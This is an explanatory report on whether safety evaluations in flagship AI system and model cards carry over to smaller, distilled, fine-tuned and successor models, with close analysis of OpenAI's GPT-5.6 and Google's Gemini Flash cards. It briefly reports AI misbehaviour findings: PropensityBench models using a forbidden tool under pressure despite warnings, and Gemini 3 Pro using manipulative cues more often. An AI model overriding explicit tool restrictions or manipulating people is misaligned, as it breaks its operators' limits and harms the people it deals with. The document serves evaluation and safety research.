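# Whether flagship system cards cover smaller, distilled and fine-tuned models

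## What a system card claims, and how derived models are made

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes the tests it ran on a model, the risks it found and the protections it put in place. Some developers call it a model card. OpenAI mostly publishes system cards, while Google DeepMind publishes model cards for its Gemini models. The best-known cards describe a developer's flagship, which is the most capable model it has released in a family at a given time.

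Besides flagship models, developers train smaller and cheaper versions, release successors, distil large models into small ones and let customers adapt a finished model to their own data. A derived model is any model that someone makes from another model, or that a developer releases as related to another model. Developers run a full round of safety tests on some derived models. For others, they cite results from a model they did test, called the reference model. A safety conclusion based on those results is an inherited result. Whether an inherited result is correct depends on the exact claim and on what the two models have in common.

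### Origins and contents of the cards

Model cards came before system cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) encouraged anyone releasing a trained model to release detailed test figures with it. They wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiling faces in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. According to the abstract, the cards are meant to clarify what a model is for and discourage its use where it would work badly. Each sample model did one narrow job, so a short document could describe it fairly well.

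A chatbot is harder to describe this way because its users deal with more than a model. The company also filters answers, monitors for abuse and can suspend accounts. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, credits Meta with formalising the argument that risk arises in the whole system, from data through model to product, and that a card for the model alone is not enough. However, the names "model card" and "system card" no longer reliably distinguish the two kinds of document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for example, lists safety filtering among its mitigations, although that filtering is part of the finished product rather than the model.

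That card is typical of the shorter ones. In eight pages it covers architecture, training data, hardware, distribution, benchmark results, known limitations, content-safety scores relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro and a table of dangerous capabilities. Under "model dependencies", Google DeepMind states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. OpenAI's cards can be much longer, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) runs to nearly eighty pages. Outside the largest companies, cards often contain less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half, so a model can have a card and still have little public safety evidence.

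Google DeepMind publishes cards in the hope that fuller information will help other companies build responsibly on its models. *Deployment safety*, the web page where OpenAI collects its cards, says the aim is to share how deployed models perform in evaluations, which risks OpenAI measures and what it does to improve. In these statements, neither company promises a card for every model it sells.

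### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Cards make three kinds of claim, and the evidence for each is different.

Capability claims describe what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. The abilities that matter most for safety are dangerous ones, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which trigger a closer examination before a model reaches a CCL. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older test set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish,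 and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the CCL.

Behavioural claims describe what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, gets its facts right, or keeps to what the user asked for. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model can work on a task without overwriting changes the user has made. In the GPT-5.6 family, the flagship model, Sol, scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites. Terra, a cheaper model, scored 0.81, and Luna, the smallest, fastest and cheapest of the three, scored 0.73.

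Testers measure capability and behaviour under different conditions. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested an August 2026 update to Sol and Luna. The company measured behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting, because the vast majority of use happens there, and capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Trying to draw out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and if it is done poorly, the test can understate the model's capability.

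Safeguard claims concern the protections around a model, such as classifiers that block unsafe answers, monitoring across conversations, account bans and restricted access. A developer can apply these to one model but not to another in the same family. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, yet the card's overview lists the family's new activation classifiers for Sol and Terra only. These classifiers monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an answer partway. OpenAI explains such differences by saying that it adapted the safeguards to each model's capability profile.

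Whether Sol's system card covers Luna therefore depends on the claim. Evidence that Luna is the weaker model is relevant to what Luna could help an attacker do, but it doesn't establish that Luna refuses as reliably as Sol or show which classifiers OpenAI runs on Luna's answers.

### How developers make derived models

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. They then train it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse certain requests. Most safety training happens in this second stage and works by changing the weights. Filters and monitors are separate programs that run alongside the model.

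A developer makes a smaller sibling of a flagship model by training a network with fewer weights, usually on much the same data and with much the same safety methods. The two models share no weights unless the developer made the smaller one by removing parts of the larger one.

A developer can build a successor either by further training an existing model's weights or by training a new model from scratch. Readers cannot tell which from the product name, so a "model dependencies" line like Google's is useful.

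Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, until the student's answers resemble the teacher's. The student has its own weights. It learns the teacher's refusal behavior only to the extent that the training outputs show it, and the developer may add separate safety training.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Customers who cannot download a model do this through a fine-tuning API, a service that trains the model on their data without giving them the weights. A fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of its source and becomes less like it as training continues.

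In the usual case, a derived model has this much in common with its source:

| Derived model | Weights | Training data | Safety training | External filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling | Its own | Largely the same | Same methods, applied afresh | The same, if the developer installs them |
| Successor | Sometimes starts from the older model's | Overlaps, with newer material | Often revised | Usually kept or updated |
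| Distilled model | Its own | Includes the teacher's outputs | Partly indirect, through those outputs | The same only if the same service hosts it |
| Customer's fine-tuned model | The source's, then altered | The source's plus the customer's | Present at the start, open to change | Usually still there while the developer hosts the model |

The categories overlap. Luna is a smaller sibling of Sol, and it could also be a distilled model. OpenAI's single description of data and training for the whole GPT-5.6 family does not mention distillation. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), an outside review of the training-data summary that OpenAI published for Luna, records it as a new model, not a fine-tuned one, but a new model could still be distilled.

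### Five levels of documentation

What the public can read about a derived model ranges from a full card to nothing at all.

- Own tests and own card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* is a separate card, with separate results, for a fast relative of GPT-5.5.
- A section in a shared card. OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026 for its new flagship, and on 22 September added an appendix on two other models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
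- A card that points to another model's results. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with more computing power behind each answer. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the company generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for the Pro version, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk.
- A launch post only. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* is the system card from that generation. It does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which left readers with the launch announcement.
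- Nothing. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts, for its own staff, would not ordinarily publish anything about the result.

These levels describe where the information appears and are only a rough guide to how much testing took place. A shared card may report some tests for every model in the family and others for the flagship alone. A developer may also have run tests that it never published.

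### Small models as the default

Coverage of small models matters partly because many people use them, often without choosing to. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users who reached their usage limit were switched to a mini version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the default for free users, with unlimited text chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described the change as giving users more chats but a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Luna became the default for the Free and Go plans in October 2026, while Plus, Pro and business customers got GPT-6 Sol.

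Voice works the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (8 July 2026) covers both GPT-Live-1, which became the default voice model for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, which became the default for free users. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*. That figure combines free and paying users, so it doesn't show how many use the mini model. OpenAI has since switched to a newer pair, and its help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists the smaller one, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, for Free and Go users.

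OpenAI did test GPT-Live-1 mini's behaviour directly, using difficult prompts drawn from real voice conversations. The mini model scored much higher than its predecessor in some categories, such as illicit behaviour (0.94 against 0.60), but lower than GPT-Live-1 in all six, including mental health (0.84 against 0.90) and self-harm (0.92 against 0.96). The gaps are modest, and OpenAI built the test from cases that its older voice models had handled badly, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often ordinary calls go wrong. Still, anyone who had seen only GPT-Live-1's results would have somewhat overestimated the mini model, which free users were talking to.

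Other conclusions in the same card depend on other models. OpenAI did not run its tests for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, on either voice model because it judged both less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. That result is inherited from GPT-5.5 Thinking, the reference model. The voice models can also delegate harder work to a text model in the background, which for GPT-Live-1 mini was GPT-5.5 Instant. The text model's safeguards apply to delegated work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

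OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews launches, judged that neither voice model could plausibly reach the High threshold when working without delegation. But the card's evaluations describe the models with delegation, to match how people would use them. Even the direct results for GPT-Live-1 mini may therefore partly reflect GPT-5.5 Instant, and they might not hold if OpenAI put a different model behind it.

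## When a test result for one model supports a claim about another

Developers use two arguments to apply one model's dangerous-capability results to another. In the weaker-model argument, a tested reference model is below a capability threshold and the derived model is weaker, so the derived model must be below the threshold too. OpenAI used this argument when it skipped its self-improvement tests for GPT-Live-1 mini because it judged the model less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In the no-material-gain argument, a developer compares a new model with a tested one, finds no important improvement and keeps the earlier conclusion. Google DeepMind uses both arguments for its Gemini models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own criteria for "similarly safe or safer" models.

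### The two arguments as inequalities

Suppose a test scores models on one dangerous ability, such as hacking, and the capability threshold is a score of T. The reference model scored S. Tests can miss part of what a model can do, so let E be the most by which the score could understate the model's real ability. Developers also leave a safety margin, M, in case they have misjudged something else, such as where the threshold belongs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a margin that allows for the limits of the company's threat modelling and evaluations. The company applies safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL).

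The weaker-model argument has two premises:

1. The reference model is safely below the threshold: S + E ≤ T − M.
2. The derived model's real ability in the same domain is no greater than the reference model's.

If both premises are true, the derived model's ability is also at most S + E and the conclusion follows, so any dispute is about the premises.

The no-material-gain argument needs one more term. Let G be the largest gain that the comparison leaves open, meaning the measured gain plus any error in measuring it. The old verdict stands if:

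S + E + G ≤ T − M

A small G does not settle this, because the answer also depends on how far below the threshold the reference model was. A gain of 3 points could take a model over the threshold if it started 2 points below, but not if it started 20 points below.

A developer can also underestimate G by treating "no statistically significant gain" as "no gain", especially on a small test. Google DeepMind's older cybersecurity test, for example, has only 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of them and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which the company treated as a large improvement. But if Gemini 3 Pro solved the same six plus five more, a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 6%, so even this near-doubling of the score would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

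### How small gains add up

The no-material-gain argument also has a weakness when a developer uses it several times in a row. In an invented example, the threshold is 50 and a fully tested model scores 40. The developer then releases four successors, each 3 points better than the last, and treats any gain under 5 points as immaterial. The measurement error is 2 points and the safety margin is 3, so a model is safely below the threshold only if its score plus error is 47 or less.

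| Model | Score | Gain over previous model | Gain over tested model | Score plus error | Safely below? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tested model | 40 | – | – | 42 | Yes |
| Successor 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 | 45 | Yes |
| Successor 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 | 48 | No |
| Successor 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 | 51 | No |
| Successor 4 | 52 | 3 | 12 | 54 | No |

Every step passes the developer's check, but the last model is over the threshold. Successor 2 already cuts into the safety margin, and successor 3 might be over the threshold, allowing for measurement error. One full test can support (T − M − S − E) / G steps, which here is 5/3, rounded down to one.

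The developer could avoid this by comparing each successor with the last fully tested model. Successor 2 would then show a gain of 6 points and trigger a new assessment. A lower warning level, such as Google's alert thresholds, also helps. Either method works only if someone tests the successors in the dangerous domain. If the developer has only general benchmark scores for them, the scores in the table are mostly guesswork.

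*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "marginal safety claims" for comparisons like these, between a new configuration of a system and a prior one. It warns that each change can invalidate older evidence, and it calls for timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions. An assessor could use such records to add up the gains.

Some developers compare their models with other companies' models instead. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model, a coding model from Meta, performed at or below the level of similar open models on chemical and biological tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning models anyone can already download. These are claims about added risk, and they don't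 establish that a model is below a threshold, since the baseline might be above it. If developers accepted small gains over the baseline, each open release could also raise the baseline for the next, and the gains could add up across companies.

### Whether "less capable" holds in the dangerous domain

Developers usually know how a derived model compares with its reference model on general benchmarks, standard sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. They may not have compared the two on virology or network intrusion. If they haven't, the second premise of the weaker-model argument rests on the assumption that a model that is worse in general is also worse at dangerous tasks. Research on correlations between benchmark scores partly supports this assumption.

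In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few underlying capability measures. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they used three such measures for 77 models, fitted their formulas to the weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would do on other complex tasks. The predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or model size. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that a single component captured about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among chat models.

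Newer work has found much the same. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a leaderboard from July 2026. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75% of total variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both studies used scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so the second only weakly confirms the first. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own benchmark collection, found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

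These correlations are high, but they allow exceptions. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that for two models picked at random, the one that scores lower on one benchmark will score higher on another about one time in five. At 0.68, this happens about one time in four. Reversals should be rarer when the derived model is far weaker than its reference model than when the two are close.

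Part of the correlation also arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that this makes benchmark scores correlate more strongly in a sample that spans several years. A flagship and its smaller version are often released together, so this trend does not support inferences from one to the other. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all.

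Sibling models differ mostly in size, and there is better evidence on how size relates to ability. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 open models and found that general ability rises very consistently with size. But they also found abilities specific to each benchmark, and improvement with size on one benchmark could accompany worse performance on another.

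The general factor may be getting weaker as developers specialise. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the main component's share of variance peaked at 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and was 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence at most.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons why scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a small model with less of it would be worse at hacking too. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. A developer could then make a small model unusually good at one thing. The article's evidence for the contingent view is a second, smaller component in the data. Models that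 score high on this component are good at operating computers but tend to be worse at vision and mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models score highest. The author does not consider this strong evidence, but Epoch AI cautions that its own capability index may give highly specialised models low scores "despite being very capable within their domain".

Most of these benchmarks test ordinary skills. Even for these skills, when Zhu used a single index built from the other benchmarks to predict scores on professional tasks, about a quarter of the variation was left unexplained. General scores are therefore reasonable evidence about a general-purpose model much weaker than its reference model, but poor evidence about a small model specialised in code or biology.

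Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two inferences can each be well supported and still not support a conclusion when combined. One study might establish that a flagship is below a hacking threshold, and another that its sibling has a lower general score. Together they don't establish that the sibling is below the threshold, because hacking ability and general score are different outcomes. Reynolds recommends checking that five things match whenever inferences are combined: the object tested, the range of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Reynolds also writes, "Product names and version families don't establish continuity."

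### Whether testers tried equally hard

The comparison between two models also depends on elicitation. In the Gemini 3 Pro cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. If testers gave a small model 10 attempts and its flagship 200, the small model would look far weaker even if the two were equally good.

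In its tests of stealth and situational awareness, Google DeepMind used 50 attempts for every model except Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* does not link fewer attempts to smaller models, but anyone relying on a comparison needs to know how many attempts each model had.

Equal attempts may not be the right standard either, because small models are cheaper to run, so a model that is weaker per attempt can be more useful per dollar. Suppose a flagship succeeds at a hacking task 1% of the time and a small model succeeds half as often at a fifth of the price (again, invented figures). For the cost of 100 flagship attempts, which give a 63% chance of at least one success, an attacker could make 500 attempts with the small model and have a 92% chance. This applies only where failed attempts do no harm and the attacker can easily recognise a success.

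Poor elicitation of the reference model makes S too low, and if E doesn't cover the shortfall, the developer may wrongly clear both models.

### How doubt limits an inherited result

A developer is never certain of either premise. The derived model can be over the threshold only if the reference model is also over it or the derived model is stronger, so the chance that the derived model is over is at most the sum of the chances of those two things. If there is a 2% chance that the reference model is over the threshold and a 5% chance that the derived model is stronger, the derived model's chance of being over it could be as high as 7%.

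Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, derived a similar limit for safety-critical software, such as a new emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. Let p be the old system's known chance of failing when needed, and c the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else about the new system, its expected chance of failure could be as high as:

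1 − (1 − p) × c

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 demands. If we are 99% confident that the new one is no worse, the upper limit on its chance of failure is about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. If we are 90% confident, the limit is about 10%. In both cases, the limit depends far more on doubt about the comparison than on the old system's excellent record.

Littlewood and colleagues also found a subtler error. An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might start with the old system's reliability estimate and update it with tests of the new one. The results are too optimistic, even though the method seems cautious.

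The parallel with AI is loose, because a capability level is not a failure rate. But here too, careful testing of the reference model cannot make an inherited result more certain than the claim that the derived model is weaker. Spending money on a better comparison of the two models may therefore do more good than testing the flagship again.

### Why behaviour and safeguards don't pass down

An upper limit on a stronger model's capability can also apply to a weaker model, because "stronger" and "weaker" rank the two on that same capability. This reasoning doesn't extend to claims about behaviour, because ranking models by capability doesn't rank them by how they behave. A model that is worse at chemistry than its flagship could be more or less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

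*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models. Each model was given a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one that the instructions warned against. The safe tool kept returning errors while messages increased the pressure, for example with tighter deadlines or threats of financial loss. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool. In one version of the test, the forbidden tool had a harmful-sounding name, and in another it had a harmless name but the same warnings.

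| Model | Harmful-sounding name | Harmless name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 83.7% |

The smaller model did worse in the OpenAI and Llama pairs and better in the Gemini pair. Across all twelve models, the score had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability as rated by LMArena users. A developer also couldn't apply a fixed correction for small models, because the gap between o3 and o4-mini grew from about 5 points to 19 when the tool had a harmless name. The lack of a consistent direction is more useful than the exact percentages, which are weak evidence about current products because the scenarios are artificial and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

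Behaviour can also change when capability doesn't, which is a problem for the no-material-gain argument. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or actions. A developer who measured only the effect on people would have missed the increase in manipulative cues.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability while others do not, and that it is hard to predict which ones will. A developer would have to measure this correlation for each behaviour before relying on it. Similar training methods do not remove the need to measure. Reynolds recounts how companies advertised legal-research tools as free of made-up answers because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found such answers on more than 17% of queries for two of the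 tools.

Safeguards depend on what the developer has installed around each model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that commercial models with comparable knowledge of chemical and biological hazards differed markedly in how well their safeguards withstood repeated attempts to bypass them. If a developer runs the same filter on a larger and a smaller model, tests of the filter on one are relevant to the other, but the smaller model may word its answers differently or be vulnerable to different attacks.

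### When the reference model is over the threshold

The weaker-model argument fails once the reference model crosses the threshold. If a flagship scores 60 against a threshold of 50, a weaker model might score 55 or 30, so the flagship's result doesn't establish whether the weaker model also crosses the threshold.

The developer can then test the smaller model directly, or it can install the stronger safeguards without finding out whether the model needs them. Installing them untested is cautious if they work on the smaller model, though it may restrict legitimate users unnecessarily. The developer can also show that the new small model is weaker than an older model that tested below the threshold. This gets harder as small models improve, because a new small model can outperform an old flagship.

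A test result for one model can support a claim about a related model for one threshold but not another. Gemini 3 Pro met Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but was below the CCL. Its result could support the claim that a weaker related model is also below the CCL, but that model would need its own test to show that it is below the alert threshold.

If the earlier model was over the threshold, the no-material-gain argument is still useful, but as a reason to keep the stronger safeguards for a successor that is about as capable. To show that the successor is still below the next higher threshold, the developer has to recalculate the remaining margin.

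### The case for not retesting everything

Full testing is slow and expensive, and much of it depends on people. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran a manipulation study with 610 participants and had experts work through detailed weapons scenarios. Outside testers ran their own evaluations, one of which used about 75,000 prompts. The company also considered early results from Panoplia Laboratories' randomised laboratory trial of whether language models help novices with biological work. That trial used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so even a flagship's assessment relied partly on tests of its predecessor.

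Inheriting evidence from an earlier system is also common outside AI. Littlewood and colleagues note that showing very high reliability by direct testing can take too many trials to be feasible, so assessors turn to experience with older systems. US regulators allow simplified approval of a medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

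Retesting a much weaker model also yields little information. A hypothetical test might catch 90% of models over a threshold and wrongly flag 5% of those below it. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being over the threshold, a flag raises that chance to less than 2%, so nearly every flag would be false. A pass only lowers a chance that was already tiny. The same test costs no more to run on a close sibling but is far more informative. If the sibling has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, a flag raises it to 82% and a pass lowers it to under 3%.

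Automated tests in the dangerous domain cost much less than human trials and give direct evidence of whether a derived model is weaker there. For a smaller sibling, a developer could start with these tests and bring in experts only if the scores came close to the flagship's. Google DeepMind did something similar for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It ran the full evaluation on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran limited tests on the final version to check whether it should repeat the rest, and did not find enough evidence to justify doing so.

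## Cards that rely on another model's results: Google's Flash series

Google sells its Gemini models in tiers. In the Gemini 3 family, Pro is the top tier, Flash is faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Google DeepMind published seven model cards for general-purpose Flash and Flash-Lite models. Each has a section on dangerous capabilities, but only the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash reports a full assessment of the model itself. In the other six, Google DeepMind relies on its tests of a different model.

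| Model | Card published | Reference model | Argument | Extra cybersecurity tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3 Pro | Weaker model | No |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 3.1 Pro | Weaker model | No |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material gain | Yes |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material gain | No |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material gain | Yes |
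| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | None | Direct testing | Part of the full assessment |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | No material gain | No |

### The reasoning in each card

The earliest of these cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), uses the weaker-model argument. The company had already tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached no CCL. Since 3 Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", the company judged it unlikely to reach one either and approved it for deployment. The company could not have based this argument on tests of the previous flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 3 Flash significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on the card's benchmarks.

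In February 2026, Google DeepMind ran a full evaluation of a new flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power per answer. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was below the alert thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. It reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but extra tests put it below the critical capability level (CCL). The next four Flash and Flash-Lite cards relied on this evaluation.

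For the first of them, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), Google DeepMind again argued that the smaller model was "less capable". The available scores support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 16.0% and 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%.

In May, Google DeepMind stopped calling the Flash model less capable and switched to the no-material-gain argument. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) states that 3.5 Flash "does not have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" relevant to frontier safety compared with 3.1 Pro, and is therefore also unlikely to reach any CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) repeated the argument in July in almost the same words.

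All three cards compare the new model with 3.1 Pro, the last fully tested model, rather than with the previous Flash model, so small gains could not add up unnoticed from one Flash model to the next.

### Flash models against Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind doesn't explain why it stopped calling the Flash models less capable, but by May the description no longer fitted its own benchmark results. 3.5 Flash beats 3.1 Pro on ten of the 13 scores that Google DeepMind reports for both models. It scored 76.2% to 3.1 Pro's 70.3% on Terminal-bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, and 1,656 to 1,314 on GDPval-AA, which rates professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, that 342-point lead means winning about 88% of head-to-head comparisons.

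3.5 Flash scored lower than 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam (40.2% against 44.4%), on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (72.1% against 77.1%) and on one of two long-document tests. In the same card, Google calls 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model". That description was defensible for academic reasoning but not for practical work with tools.

By July, 3.6 Flash was ahead of 3.1 Pro on all ten scores that Google DeepMind reports for both. This partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, since the July table leaves out Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, but several of the gaps are large. The table below combines results from the two July cards.

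| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 54.2% | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 12% | – | 37% | 49% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (command line) | 73.8% | 54.0% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (knowledge work) | 965 | 1,140 | 1,349 | 1,421 |
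| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 76.2% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 83.0% |

A model's score can change from one card to the next. On Terminal-bench 2.1, 3.1 Pro has 70.3% in the May card but 73.8% in the July card, although both list the same testing software. The score for 3.5 Flash stayed at 76.2%, so its lead over 3.1 Pro shrank from 5.9 points to 2.4. Google DeepMind doesn't explain the change, which could come from a new run or different settings. Because scores can shift this much, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence in either direction.

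3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, 21 points higher than 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats a closely related skill, machine-learning research and development, as a risk domain. The company reported this gain and, in the same document, no material increase in the framework's domains.

### Google's case for relying on 3.1 Pro

Both statements can be true. Google DeepMind defines a CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route, so a model can improve a lot at one of these capabilities and still lack the others. In machine learning, the CCLs concern speeding up or automating AI research, which takes more than solving separate engineering problems.

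The February tests of 3.1 Pro give some idea of how high the alert threshold is. Google DeepMind reports that the model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering challenges scored relative to human performance, up from 1.04 for 3 Pro. In one challenge, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Its average across all the challenges was still below the alert threshold, so a high MLE-Bench score alone doesn't establish that 3.6 Flash was near a CCL.

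The benchmark tables may also understate the reference model's capabilities. Google DeepMind ran most of its February safety tests in Deep Think mode, but the tables in the Flash cards list 3.1 Pro without that label. With Deep Think, 3.1 Pro might have matched 3.6 Flash on some of these benchmarks. The mode would make little difference in cybersecurity, where the company found no sign that it made 3.1 Pro more capable.

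The main weakness in Google's case is that it hasn't published the comparison. It refers to "our assessments" but doesn't name the tests, give scores or explain how large a gain would count as material. A RE-Bench score for 3.6 Flash would have answered much of the question about machine learning. A public benchmark suggests a substantial gain, but Google says it found none in its unpublished assessment. 3.6 Flash was plausibly below the CCLs, but there is much less public support for the claim that it was no better than 3.1 Pro in the machine-learning domain.

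### Extra cybersecurity tests

For cybersecurity, Google DeepMind ran additional tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. It found both models below the CCL. Neither card includes scores from these tests, but the conclusions are stronger because they are based on direct evidence.

Google DeepMind treats cybersecurity differently because of what it calls a "safety buffer". It sets the alert threshold far enough below the CCL that models should not cross the gap between two rounds of testing. If a flagship is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round won't reach the CCL. It also tests earlier if it detects a significant jump in capability. In February, 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for CBRN, manipulation and machine learning. In cybersecurity it had already reached the alert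 threshold, but not the CCL.

The same reasoning applies to 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Google DeepMind reports no extra cybersecurity tests for that model. Its card relies on the same reference model as the 3.6 Flash card and has the same date on the company's index. The company may have run extra tests without reporting them, or decided that a model this small didn't need them.

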